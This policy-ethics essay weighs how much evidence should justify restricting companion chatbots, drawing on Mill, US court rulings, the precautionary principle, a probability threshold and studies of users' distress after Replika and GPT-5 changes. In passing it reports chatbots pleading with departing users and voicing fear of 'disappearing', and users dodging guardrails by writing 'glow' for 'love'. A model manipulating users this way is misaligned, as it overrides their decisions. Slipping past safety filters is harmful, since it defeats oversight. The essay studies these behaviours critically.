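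Powers and colleagues explain the classes by the value of self-determination, which they understand as having a substantial say over the general course of one's life. They draw support from *The Subjection of Women*, where Mill argued about whether and whom to marry, entry to the professions, education and control of property. If others kept a person from making these decisions, that person would be living under a kind of despotism, but being able to buy only correctly labelled medicine would not have that effect.

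Powers and colleagues find similar distinctions in later liberals. Rawls gave special priority to a short list of basic liberties, which did not include freedom of contract. Ronald Dworkin observed that he had no political right to drive up Lexington Avenue in New York. The city needs a justification for making it one-way, but not a special one. They compare this to a civil trial, in which neither side starts with an advantage.

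Powers and colleagues' reading of Mill has a weakness, however. Mill said that the case for free trade rests on different grounds from the case for individual liberty, but he called those grounds "equally solid". More importantly, he made an exception for laws that aim to make a commodity impossible or difficult to obtain, such as the bans on alcohol and opium he objected to on the buyer's behalf. Powers and colleagues accept that a trade rule needs more scrutiny if it interferes with a buyer's plan of life, but Mill's exception is broader because it covers goods, such as alcohol, that are seldom part of anyone's plan of life.

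As an account of Mill, then, the three classes fit labelling rules much better than they fit bans. Powers and colleagues call their framework Millian but do not claim that Mill held every part of it, so it can still stand as their own proposal.

### Forming an attachment and selling one

There is a good case for giving the strongest protection to the freedom to form an attachment to a chatbot. A man who gives up dating for a companion chatbot makes a decision that may affect the rest of his life as much as a marriage would, so if the choice of whom to marry needs that protection, his decision does too. Affection is also a state of mind, and Mill put thought and feeling firmly within the individual's domain.

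One argument for weaker protection of personal choice is that most people who use chatbots are not choosing a way of life. They may talk to an app for ten minutes on the bus or ask an assistant which washing machine to buy. A law requiring the app to say a plain goodbye would affect them about as much as a one-way street does. Powers and colleagues also think that self-determination requires freedom from domination by others. A company can alter or withdraw a companion whenever it likes, so a user who builds a life around one is partly in the company's power. On this view, some regulation of companions would make their users freer.

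Many attachments start small and a few become very important, and it is hard to write a general rule that separates the two. Meany would not want officials to try, because he thinks liberty is no longer the default once they can rank freedoms. His worry is reasonable here, since a widow's nightly conversation may look as trivial as a phone game to anyone but her. But nearly everyone ranks freedoms to some extent. We expect a better reason for a law against marrying than for a speed limit. Legislators who have to rank attachments to chatbots should give a lot of weight to what users say about them.

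Selling an attachment looks much more like ordinary trade. The company has an interest in revenue, but it has no life plan that the law could disrupt. If a government requires it to state its prices clearly, or stops it from advertising "infinite" memory that the product lacks, no adult loses a relationship. The best argument for protecting the seller is that most users cannot form the attachment without one. Someone who buys gin can keep the bottle after the shop closes, but a companion that runs on a company's servers disappears when the company switches it off.

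Each view of the seller is right about some rules. Rules on billing, advertising and record-keeping mainly affect the seller, so the state needs only an adequate reason for them. A rule that takes companions off the market or erases their memory also affects the buyer, so Mill's exception for limits on the buyer's liberty applies. A limit on warmth is harder to classify because it leaves the product on sale but changes the part that users care about most.

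### Proof of safety before launch

In *From Bans to Recalls*, a policy brief for the Brookings Institution, Bernstein (2026) proposes regulating companion chatbots somewhat as the United States regulates medicines. Bernstein wants governments to act before people come to depend on the chatbots, and would give the other two burdens to their makers. Before launch, a company would have to show that its chatbot stays within guardrails, does not foster excessive use and does not displace human relationships.

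This would change the test for regulation. At present, US regulators treat software as a medical device only if its maker intends it for a medical purpose. A companion chatbot sold as entertainment is exempt, even if its users are as depressed as those of a therapy app. Bernstein would base the test on a product's effect on health, whatever its maker intended.

Approval before launch comes too late for products already in use, so she considers recall the most urgent tool. The Food and Drug Administration, the Federal Trade Commission or a new body would have the power to order a harmful chatbot off the market. The regulator might seldom need to use that power, since most recalls of cars and medical devices are voluntary, partly because manufacturers know that a regulator could order one. A chatbot company could often comply by sending out a software update, as makers of connected cars already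 do. Companies would also have to report harmful effects and changes in how people use their products, such as spending more time on them.

Bernstein stresses that a refusal or recall need not be final. More than a third of drug applications first receive a letter listing their deficiencies, and most companies that reapply eventually succeed. She also expects common standards to help careful companies, which now risk losing users to rivals with more addictive products.

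Bernstein's proposal centres on children. She argues that bills to keep minors away from companion chatbots, usually described as bans, are really recalls, because a redesigned product could return. For adults she suggests a narrower power to remove chatbots that lack guardrails, encourage suicide or induce psychosis. Yet she also says a regulator could require a company to show that a recalled product does not erode adults' social skills before it returns.

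These bills are stricter than the word "recall" suggests. A recall normally follows a finding that a particular product is defective, whereas the bills cover a whole class of products. They often restrict simulated companionship itself, so a companion chatbot could return to the market only if it stopped offering companionship. That may be acceptable for a 12-year-old, but applying the same rule to adults would ban them from using companion chatbots.

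Her evidence of a public health problem is also weaker for adults than she suggests. She reports that Americans aged 15 to 24 spent about 150 minutes a day with friends in person in 2003 and 35 minutes in 2024, and that loneliness raises the risk of premature death by 26%. Neither figure measures the effect of chatbots, and companions like today's barely existed for most of that period. Although an approval system does not require the state to prove that each product is harmful, the state still needs a good reason to put companions into such a system, and trials that found average effects close to zero do not provide a strong one.

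### What approval would cost

Testing a new drug takes years, and a similar approval process for chatbots could keep them from people who would have found comfort in them and who would never know what they missed. If Replika did halt some users' suicidal thoughts, a long delay might have led to deaths. Bernstein replies that waiting to regulate isn't neutral either, because everyone who uses these products in the meantime is a test subject. Both points are correct, so the harm from delay depends on how much good and harm the product does, which nobody yet knows.

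Frequent updates make an approval requirement harder to apply to chatbots than to drugs. A drug remains the same molecule for decades, while developers may replace a chatbot's model several times a year. If every version needed approval, even a correction that stopped dangerous replies would have to wait. A regulator could exempt safety corrections, but it would have to decide which changes qualified. It might, for example, treat making a companion colder as a correction when users would consider it a serious loss.

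Safety is also hard to define for a conversation. Guardrails are the easiest part to test, because a laboratory can send a chatbot thousands of messages from simulated people in crisis and count the dangerous replies. To show that a chatbot does not displace human relationships, a company would have to know what its users would otherwise have done with that time. It would also need tens of thousands of trial participants to rule out rare injuries. The standard also favors some ways of life over others, since a man who wanted a chatbot companion instead of a girlfriend, and is happy with it, would count as evidence against the product.

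Small companies would find approval hardest to afford. If a trial cost $10 million, that would be 2 cents per user for an assistant with 500 million users and $2,000 per user for a companion app with 5,000. This would give a further advantage to the large assistants, which most people who seek company from AI already use. Many free models that people run on their own computers have no company behind them that would pay for a trial. A regulator could exempt products with few users, but a small app might still be dangerous to its users.

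These objections count much less against a power to recall chatbots. Adults could use a new chatbot unless a regulator had evidence against it, and if the evidence were unclear, the regulator would lose. The company would still have to report what it knew. Recalls can distress users too, as Replika's withdrawal of erotic role play seems to have done, but recalling only one feature, such as a chatbot's pleading with users who say goodbye, would avoid most of that distress.

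### What American courts require

In the United States, the Constitution partly determines who bears the burden of proof. The main precedent is *Brown v. Entertainment Merchants Association* (2011), in which the Supreme Court struck down a California law against selling or renting violent video games to minors. The Court applied *strict scrutiny*, which requires a state to show that restricting speech is necessary to solve an actual problem.

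California admitted that it could not show a direct causal link between violent video games and harm to children, but argued that its legislature could infer one from competing studies. Justice Antonin Scalia, writing for the majority, answered that the state "bears the risk of uncertainty" and that "ambiguous proof will not suffice". Most of the research showed correlation, and the effects were tiny. In one study, children who had just played a violent game were more likely to complete "explo_e" as "explode" than as "explore". The state's expert admitted finding the same effects from Bugs Bunny cartoons, which California did not restrict.

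Justice Stephen Breyer dissented. He cited experiments and long-term studies that he thought showed causation, along with warnings from associations of paediatricians and psychologists. He admitted that he could not say which experts were right, so he would have deferred to the legislature. Scalia replied that the burden was California's, and that a judge who could not tell which studies were right had no basis for finding that the state had met it.

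If *Brown* governs chatbots, a state could hardly forbid them to express affection to adults. There is experimental evidence that warmth increases attachment, but attachment is not in itself an injury, and the state would have to explain why it restricted chatbots and not romance novels. The majority also said that it makes no difference whether a law restricts creating, distributing or consuming speech. This leaves little room in American law for treating the sale of attachment as ordinary commerce, at least where the product is speech.

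Courts have not settled whether chatbot output is speech. Bernstein writes that they have declined to treat it as protected, but the judge in the *Garcia* case only declined to decide the question at an early stage. Bernstein also argues that sycophancy and humanlike design are functions of a product, so courts would apply *intermediate scrutiny*. Under that test, a law must serve an important interest without restricting much more speech than it needs to, and judges give more weight to a legislature's predictions than they do under strict scrutiny. The choice of test could therefore decide who loses when the science is unclear.

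**Age checks.** In *Free Speech Coalition v. Paxton* (2025), the Supreme Court applied the milder test and upheld a Texas law that requires pornography sites to verify their users' ages. The majority regarded the burden on adults as incidental to keeping children away from material the state may deny them. An adult who wants a sexual chatbot might therefore have to prove their age, but the ruling gives less support to age checks for an adult who wants to talk to a chatbot about grief.

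Lower courts have since disagreed about age rules for social media. In June 2026, a federal appeals court sided with Ohio over its restrictions on minors, according to Masnick and Gellis of Techdirt, a technology news site. Masnick complains that the judges relied on horror stories and ignored the evidence on the other side. The same month, a federal judge blocked Nebraska's age verification and parental consent rules but left in place a requirement to give parents a monitoring dashboard, according to MediaPost's *Judge Blocks Social Media Law On First Amendment Grounds* (2026).

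In August, a judge refused to block a California law on addictive feeds for minors. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Judge won't block California's addictive-feeds law* that the judge considered a personalised feed a "mirror" of the user's interests and not speech. A sycophantic chatbot also reflects its user, but it writes new sentences while a feed selects existing posts, so other judges may not accept the comparison.

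The U.S. Supreme Court's *Chiles v. Salazar* (2026) makes it harder to justify rules on chatbots that give advice by pointing to states' long history of regulating doctors and therapists. Colorado had forbidden licensed counsellors to try to change a minor's sexual orientation or gender identity. Kaley Chiles, a counsellor who only talks to her clients, challenged the law. The Court ruled 8–1 that, as applied to her, the law discriminated between viewpoints because it let her help a client accept an identity but not change it, and that the lower courts should have applied much stricter scrutiny.

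Colorado had compared its law to malpractice suits. The majority replied that a patient who sues for malpractice must prove that a breach of duty caused an injury, which leaves professionals room to speak. Under Colorado's law, it said, the state could punish a counsellor for the opinion alone. Justice Elena Kagan, joined by Justice Sonia Sotomayor, added that a viewpoint-neutral law would raise a harder question. Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson, the only dissenter, thought that states must be able to regulate treatment even when it consists of talking. Bloomberg Law's *Chiles Alters Trajectory for Professional Speech Cases* (2026) predicts that the decision will affect other rules on medical practice.

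If chatbots receive similar protection, a ban on posing as a licensed therapist would probably survive, because the First Amendment gives little protection to fraud. A company might challenge a rule against flattery by arguing that it lets a chatbot criticise users but not praise them. A requirement that medical answers be accurate seems neutral, but the *Chiles* majority was wary of letting the state enforce a medical consensus that may change. Injured users could still sue, but each would have to prove that the chatbot caused their injury.

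### Evidence that only the companies hold

Users of a companion app cannot find out whether it harms 1 user in 10,000, and neither can state legislatures. The company can at least begin to, because it knows how long people talk, how often they return after saying they want to stop, and how the chatbot responds to people who mention suicide. Bernstein points out that companies already collect such data for advertising and for training their models, so much of the extra cost is in sharing it.

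Fairness supports giving this duty to the company, because it profits from the product and can produce the evidence most cheaply. At present, a company that looks for harm may create evidence for a lawsuit against it, so it is safer not to look. Requiring every company to look would also correct this incentive, because none would suffer for having looked.

Three objections affect how such a duty should work:

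- **Privacy.** The records contain people's most intimate conversations. Companies could publish totals and give vetted researchers access to conversations only with users' consent.
- **Missing outcomes.** A log may show that a man talked until three in the morning, but not whether he lost his job or was glad of the company, so researchers would still need surveys.
- **Selective reporting.** Companies can choose flattering measures, and the tobacco industry's manufactured doubt is a warning about letting sellers control the research. Regulators should set the measures in advance and let outsiders check them.

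A reporting duty is an interference and needs justification, but it takes nothing away from adult users. Even a strong believer in the presumption of liberty could accept it, since adults who know the risks can choose better. Premise 5 therefore gives companies no good reason to withhold what they know.

A duty to report data does not mean that a company should lose whenever the data are inconclusive. Rare injuries are hard to detect, so an honest company may report everything and still not settle whether its chatbot causes harm. But if a company hides or destroys its records, a regulator could assume that the missing data would have hurt the company's case, just as courts sometimes let a jury do when a party destroys documents.

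### The precautionary principle

Some people would decide every unclear case against the company. They can appeal to the precautionary principle, which comes from environmental policy and has a weak and a strong version. Under the weak version, which governments adopted in the Rio Declaration of 1992, a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible damage. This is hard to dispute, since governments never have full certainty, but it leaves open how much evidence is enough.

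The strong version of the precautionary principle puts the burden of proof on whoever proposes a new activity. A group of scientists, lawyers and campaigners endorsed it in the Wingspread Statement of 1998. Applied to chatbots, it would keep a new companion off the market until its maker had shown it was safe, much as Bernstein proposes.

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein argued in *Laws of Fear* (2005) that the strong version of the precautionary principle cannot guide anyone, because regulation also creates risks. A regulator that holds back a new medicine protects some patients from side effects and leaves others without treatment. If the principle forbids every action that might cause serious harm, it forbids both approving the medicine and delaying it. Sunstein thought people miss this because they notice vivid dangers and overlook the risks of preventing them.

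His objection applies to the proposal to shut off a companion chatbot for a day after its user mentions self-harm. Both talking to the chatbot and spending the night alone could put the user's life at risk, so regulators cannot choose between them by following a rule to avoid possible deaths.

Defenders of precaution have a partial answer. The philosopher Daniel Steel argued in *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle* (2015) that a sensible version of the principle must be consistent, so it cannot recommend a measure that the same reasoning would condemn. It would therefore rule out the shut-off if that carried a comparable risk, but it could still support measures that carry little risk themselves. One such measure is stopping a chatbot from claiming to suffer when its user leaves, since a plain goodbye seems unlikely to seriously hurt anyone.

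Precaution is also more reasonable where waiting would make a harm hard to undo, as Bernstein fears it would with companion chatbots. But laws are hard to undo too, because businesses adapt to them and officials gain a reason to defend them. A legislature that acts on weak evidence could set its law to expire after, say, three years unless supporters show that it has worked. The state would then get the benefit of the doubt only for those three years.

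## What evidence would justify which restriction

Legislators can err by restricting a harmless chatbot feature or by leaving a harmful one unrestricted. How sure they need to be before acting depends on how bad each mistake would be.

### A decision rule

Suppose a legislature is considering a restriction on some practice. Let *p* be the probability that the practice is harmful on balance. Let *H* be the loss the restriction would prevent if the practice is harmful, and *L* the loss it would cause if the practice is not. Leaving the practice alone has an expected cost of *p* × *H*, while restricting it has an expected cost of (1 − *p*) × *L*. Restriction is the better bet when the first cost is larger, which gives:

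restrict when *p* > *L* ÷ (*L* + *H*)

Suppose, for example, that *H* is 40 and a daily time limit for all adults has an *L* of 10. The threshold is 10 ÷ 50, or 0.20, so the legislature should impose the limit if it thinks there is more than a one in five chance that unlimited use is harmful. Suppose also that banning chatbots from pleading with users who say goodbye would prevent the same loss but has an *L* of only 1. The threshold for that ban is 1 ÷ 41, or about 0.02.

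Someone who values liberty highly might give its loss five times as much weight. For the time limit, *L* would become 50 and the threshold would rise to about 0.56. For the ban on pleading, the threshold would rise only to 0.11. Two people who agree about the evidence but value liberty differently can therefore disagree about the time limit and still agree about the ban.

Under the rule, "more likely than not" is the right standard of proof only when *L* and *H* are equal. Haidt and Rausch proposed that standard for social media while arguing that children would lose little from a mistaken restriction. If they are right about that, they could have asked for less evidence.

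*H* depends on how well the restriction works. If the time limit prevented only half the expected loss, *H* would be 20 and the threshold 0.33. The threshold also depends on what else the legislature could do. Suppose a milder measure would prevent 30 of the 40 units of loss and has an *L* of 1. Replacing it with the time limit would prevent 10 more units but raise *L* by 9, so the legislature would need a probability above 9 ÷ 19, or about 0.47, to justify going further.

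### Objections to the arithmetic

These numbers are guesses. Nobody has measured *H* or *L* for any chatbot rule, and an advocate can choose figures that give the desired answer. A legislature can partly protect itself by trying a wide range of figures. If a measure passes with all of them, as the ban on pleading does here, more precise figures would hardly matter. If the result depends on which figures are used, as it does for the time limit, the legislature needs better evidence or has to admit that it is making a judgement about values.

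The rule also treats harm as a single yes-or-no question and ignores who bears the losses. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy makes a similar point about New York's soda tax. People who asked only whether the state could interfere with what New Yorkers drank overlooked whether the tax fell mainly on already disadvantaged people. A limit on companion chatbots could likewise hurt isolated people most, since they have the fewest alternatives.

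A deeper objection is that rights may not be something we can weigh against harms at all. A follower of Feinberg would say that the state may not override a competent adult's voluntary choice about their own life, however much harm that would prevent. Making *L* enormous does not capture this view, because the threshold would approach 1 and the state could still act if it were certain. Someone who holds this view could therefore use the rule only for measures that don't override such choices, such as a duty on companies to share data.

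*Public health ethical issues*, a 2007 British report by the Nuffield Council on Bioethics, recommends three tests of proportionality rather than a formula. The aim must be important enough to justify the means, the means must suit the aim, and any less intrusive means must be inadequate. The council says that applying these tests takes judgement in the particular circumstances. Having to do the arithmetic can at least make a legislator state that judgement openly.

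### What users lose when a companion changes

Companies have already changed or withdrawn many companions, and their users' reactions are the best available evidence about *L*.

On February 3, 2023, Italy's data protection authority ordered Replika to stop processing Italians' data, citing reports that minors could see sexual content. In response, Replika strengthened its age checks and removed erotic role play for all users worldwide, including adults. Companions that used to flirt now replied, "let's change the subject". In late March, the company let people who had joined before February restore their old companions.

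*Lessons From an App Update at Replika AI* (De Freitas, Castelo and colleagues, 2024) analysed 12,793 Reddit posts from the weeks before and after the change. Negative posts rose from about 23 a day to 141, while positive ones rose from 24 to 60. Posts that mentioned mental health problems rose from 4 (0.13% of the total) to 63 (0.65%). The researchers also read 100 posts that their software had classified as sad; 60 linked the sadness to changes in the companion and 40 to its complete loss.

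These figures show that some users were badly upset, but not how many. Contented users had less reason to post, and 63 posts are very few for an app with millions of users. The researchers therefore ran an experiment in which 320 users of companion apps imagined an update. When the update made their companion cold, they rated their mourning at 51 out of 100 on average, compared with 8 when nothing changed. When the update made the companion cold but they could restore the original, the average was 39. People may react differently to a real loss, but the result suggests that a change does less damage if users can reverse it.

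A similar reaction followed a change to a general-purpose assistant in August 2025, when OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 as ChatGPT's default model. Users who had treated GPT-4o as a companion called its successors "cold" and "soulless", according to *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026), and the backlash led OpenAI to restore the old model temporarily for paying users. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (2026) describes the loss of a companion as "technology bereavement". In research that De Freitas summarises, the move to GPT-5 produced weaker signs of loss than Replika's change had. After both updates, people who described the chatbot as an attachment partner were more likely than others to express poor mental health.

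Lee, Bo and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Lovers*, analysed 41,867 posts and comments from a Reddit community for people with AI partners, along with 43 survey responses and 13 interviews. The community's mood had been improving before GPT-5 appeared, barely changed on the day itself, and then began to decline. People also complained about new safety guardrails. One said the chatbot had made fun of them for "oversharing", and others compared the change to censorship or a lobotomy. But some users preferred GPT-5 because it was clearer and less sycophantic.

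Few of these users ended the relationship. They saved long records of their conversations and used them to recreate the companion on Claude, Grok, Gemini or a model running on their own computer. One interviewee wrote "glow" instead of "love" to avoid triggering the guardrails. Lee and colleagues studied unusually committed users, so most people might have stopped. But if the most attached users are the ones a restriction is meant to protect, their ability to evade it greatly reduces *H*.

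*Disrupted Companionship* (Do, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) is the broadest study, covering 30 changes and shutdowns on 19 platforms between February 2023 and May 2026. It analysed Reddit posts with a statistical model that allowed for background trends, and found immediate increases in expressions of anxiety, stress, grief and suicidal feeling. Reactions tended to be worse when a change removed the features that sustained the relationship, and when the company gave users little help with the transition.

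Except for shutdowns and lost access, Do and colleagues included only changes that users had visibly objected to, so their results cannot show how often a change upsets people. They also cite an experiment in which advance warning reduced people's sense of loss when an AI interaction ended. A legislature that restricted companions could reduce *L* by requiring notice and a way to export conversations, or by applying the rule only to new users.

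Distress at losing a companion chatbot does not prove that it was good for its user, since smokers deprived of cigarettes are distressed too. To find out whether it was, researchers would have to follow the same users for months. The companion was probably harming those who felt better than before the loss once their distress had passed, and probably helping those who stayed lonelier.

### The ladder of intervention

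The Nuffield Council on Bioethics ranks public health measures by how far they limit choice. Its ladder runs from doing nothing or monitoring, through providing information, enabling choice, changing the default, offering incentives, imposing disincentives and restricting choice, to eliminating choice. Higher rungs need stronger justification. The council adds that doing nothing also needs justification, since a country without speed limits would have more road deaths.

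The main chatbot measures fit on the ladder roughly as follows.

| Measure | Rung | Finding that would support it | Does the finding exist? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monitoring and data access | Monitor | Records reveal problems that outsiders would otherwise miss | Partly |
| Disclosure | Provide information | Users hold false beliefs that a notice corrects | False beliefs, yes; correction, no |
| Crisis referral | Enable choice | Users who receive a referral get help or harm themselves less | Not shown |
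| Break reminders | Provide information | Users stop when they meant to | Not shown |
| Changed defaults | Change the default | Most users do as well or better, and others can easily switch back | Partly |
| Ban on manipulative design | Restrict choice | The design keeps people from doing what they have decided to do | Yes, over minutes |
| Usage cap | Restrict choice | Heavy use causes harm, and a cap reduces it | No |
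| Prohibition for adults | Eliminate choice | Severe, common harm that no redesign can prevent | No |

In *Snakes and Ladders* (2016), the bioethicist Angus Dawson rejects the ladder, arguing that no clear measure puts the rungs in order. For example, a new cycle lane sits above an information campaign, though it takes away no one's freedom. He also objects that the ladder draws attention only to liberty, although the council says it values fairness and welfare too. *A balanced intervention ladder* (2015) proposes a two-sided version, in which a measure can increase or reduce autonomy.

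Chatbot regulation illustrates both criticisms of the ladder. A ban on chatbots pleading with users who try to leave belongs near the top because it restricts what companies may offer, yet it helps users carry out a decision they have already made. Switching off memory by default sits lower, but someone whose companion suddenly forgot three years of conversations would lose much more. The ladder is a useful list of options, but legislators should judge each measure by what it would take from users.

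### Matching the measures to the evidence

**Monitoring** needs the least evidence to justify it because it burdens users little if companies protect their privacy. Some evidence also suggests that it could give early warning. *Three Years of r/ChatGPT* (2026) found that Reddit posts about emotional engagement with ChatGPT began to rise in May 2024, shortly after GPT-4o appeared and long before OpenAI publicly committed to act on the mental health effects of its product. The trend was visible in public posts alone, and OpenAI could have learned much more about it from its own records.

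**Disclosure** corrects fewer errors than legislators may hope. Fraser, Szczuka and Ciriello (2026), in *Regulating Artificial Intimacy*, point out that people can respond emotionally to a chatbot while knowing what it is, and may deliberately suspend disbelief. They still, reasonably, support notices because these are cheap and may help some users. But a notice about a specific misconception, such as what the companion can remember, might be more useful than another reminder that it is an AI. Researchers could test this by showing different notices to randomly chosen groups of users and later asking what they believed. They should also check which users learned anything, because the Nuffield Council warns that better-off people often benefit most from health information.

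**Crisis referral** is the clearest case for acting without proof, because preventing a suicide matters far more than the brief irritation of an unnecessary phone number. California requires operators to report each year how many referrals they make, but not how many people then call. A referral can do more harm if it ends the conversation or makes the person less willing to talk, since some of the people Lee and colleagues studied found abrupt redirections distressing. A chatbot that gave the number and kept talking would avoid most of that harm. Fraser and colleagues note that OpenAI considers reliable detection of distress the main obstacle, so regulators should ask how many people in danger a system misses as well as how many it refers.

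**Break reminders** impose almost as little burden, but their benefit is more doubtful. The trials by Kirk, Fang, Guingrich and their colleagues did not test them. A company could show reminders to half its users and ask both halves whether they had talked for longer than they intended. Until results are available, legislators could reasonably require reminders that users can turn off, but a compulsory hourly interruption would need evidence that it helps.

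**Changed defaults** have better support. In Kirk and colleagues' trial, colder chatbots produced less attachment and were just as helpful. But some users value warmth, and some people in Lee and colleagues' survey said that better memory had deepened their relationship. A default respects these users' preferences if they can change it with one tap. It should apply only to new accounts, because existing users would feel that someone they know had changed.

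**Banning manipulative design** has stronger evidence behind it than any other limit on what companies may offer. De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp found that pleading and similar tactics kept people in conversations they had chosen to end. It is unknown whether a ban would improve anyone's health, but a ban meant to protect users' decisions does not need to. *L* is still not zero, because some of Lee and colleagues' interviewees described companions that resisted ending a conversation or expressed fear of "disappearing", and these displays often strengthened the bond. This is another reason to exempt users who request them.

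**Usage caps** would need evidence that long use causes harm and that people who reach the cap don't continue elsewhere. So far, researchers have found only a correlation between heavy use and loneliness. Regulators would also need evidence for where to set the cap. Four hours a day would be a sensible limit if harm rose sharply after that point, but any limit would be arbitrary if harm rose gradually. A cap that users set for themselves avoids these problems.

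**Prohibition for adults** would require a finding comparable to the one for smoking, and the trials so far have produced nothing close. Users' reactions when companions were withdrawn also suggest that *L* would be large. On this evidence, even someone who gave liberty no special weight would have little reason to support a ban.

### Relational accountability

Fraser and colleagues think governments rely too heavily on what they call "locks and blocks", meaning age gates that keep people out and filters that stop harmful replies. These measures cannot deal with problems that develop gradually, such as a user who comes to depend on a companion over months without receiving a message that a filter would catch.

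Fraser and colleagues would add relational and accountability measures. Relational measures address the user's relationship with the chatbot. OpenAI, for example, tells its models to respect users' real-world relationships and can move a severely distressed user to a less emotive model. Accountability measures make companies answer to outsiders. Australia's online safety code, for example, requires generative AI providers to handle complaints, report annually and employ safety staff, with penalties of up to A$49.9 million. Fraser and colleagues consider OpenAI the most advanced on relational measures but unaccountable. They rate Australia as strong on accountability but weak on relational measures.

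Their larger proposal is a general duty of care. A provider would have to take reasonable steps to prevent foreseeable harm and act in users' best interests, and it could not escape liability just by completing a checklist. They argue that the law often places duties on those who profit from other people's reliance on them. They want this duty in addition to age gates for children. For adults, it could be an alternative to limits on access, because it would regulate how a company treats its users while leaving them free to use the product.

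Another advantage of the duty over age gates and filters is that it could cover harm from withdrawing or changing a companion. A company that knew thousands of people were attached to a companion might have to give notice before changing it. It might even have to reconsider moving a user to a colder model while they are distressed, because the change could feel like abandonment.

The main danger is the phrase "best interests". The widow who talks to her companion every night thinks it is good for her, but a company that feared a lawsuit might decide otherwise. An open-ended duty could lead companies to make their products more cautious for everyone, as critics of vague rules expect. Fraser and colleagues admit that companies would press for clearer limits, and say that similar pressure turned a broad duty in Britain into a set of specific rules. They offer no evidence that a duty of care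 would reduce harm, and leave a full account of the duty for later work. A narrower duty to respect users' stated goals and avoid foreseeable serious injury would fit better with premise 1.

### Studies that would change the answer

*The Ethical and Legal Complexities of Regulating Companion AI Chatbots* (Teo, Porsdam Mann and Jurcys, forthcoming 2027) notes how little research covers the longer-term effects of companions. The table lists studies that would help to fill that gap, each of which could support or weaken the case for a restriction.

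| Study | Result that would favour restriction | Result that would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Year-long trial with clinical outcomes | More depression, self-harm or lost work among companion users | No difference, or better health |
| Follow-up after a product changes or closes | Users recover and end up better off than before | Lasting loneliness, or a move to less safe products |
| Company data on dose and response | Harm rises when something other than the user's mood increases use | Heavy use does no harm once researchers allow for earlier problems |
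| Effects on subgroups | Harm spread across ordinary users | Harm limited to a few people whom companies can identify and help |
| Comparison of places with and without a law | Fewer crises where the law applies | No change, or more distress |

Long trials are practical for common conditions but much harder for rare injuries. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in depression from 8% to 9% of users, researchers would need about 12,000 people in each group. To have the same chance of detecting a risk that doubled from 1 in 10,000 to 2 in 10,000, they would need about 235,000. Only a large company could run a trial of that size, which it could do by releasing a new version to randomly chosen users before everyone else. With users' consent, independent researchers could then link the version each user received to that user's health records.

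Natural experiments are cheaper. Nine state laws on companion chatbots take effect in 2027, so researchers could compare users in those states with users elsewhere, provided companies do not change the product nationwide. Company data would be most useful where chance had changed people's use of a chatbot. For example, if a server failure cut off some users for a night, researchers could compare their sleep and mood with those of users who kept access.

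Subgroup results could matter more than any average. Eight of Lee and colleagues' 13 interviewees volunteered that they were neurodivergent, and several said this was why the relationship suited them. The sample is far too small to establish a benefit, but these accounts are a good reason to look for one before restricting everybody. Researchers should name the subgroups in advance to guard against chance findings.

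Teo and colleagues note that some vulnerabilities emerge only through use. Someone who seems healthy on joining may become dependent months later, so a questionnaire at sign-up would miss them. If most harm arose this way, targeted protection would require companies to keep monitoring how users were doing. That would reduce users' privacy, so a mild rule for everyone could be less intrusive.
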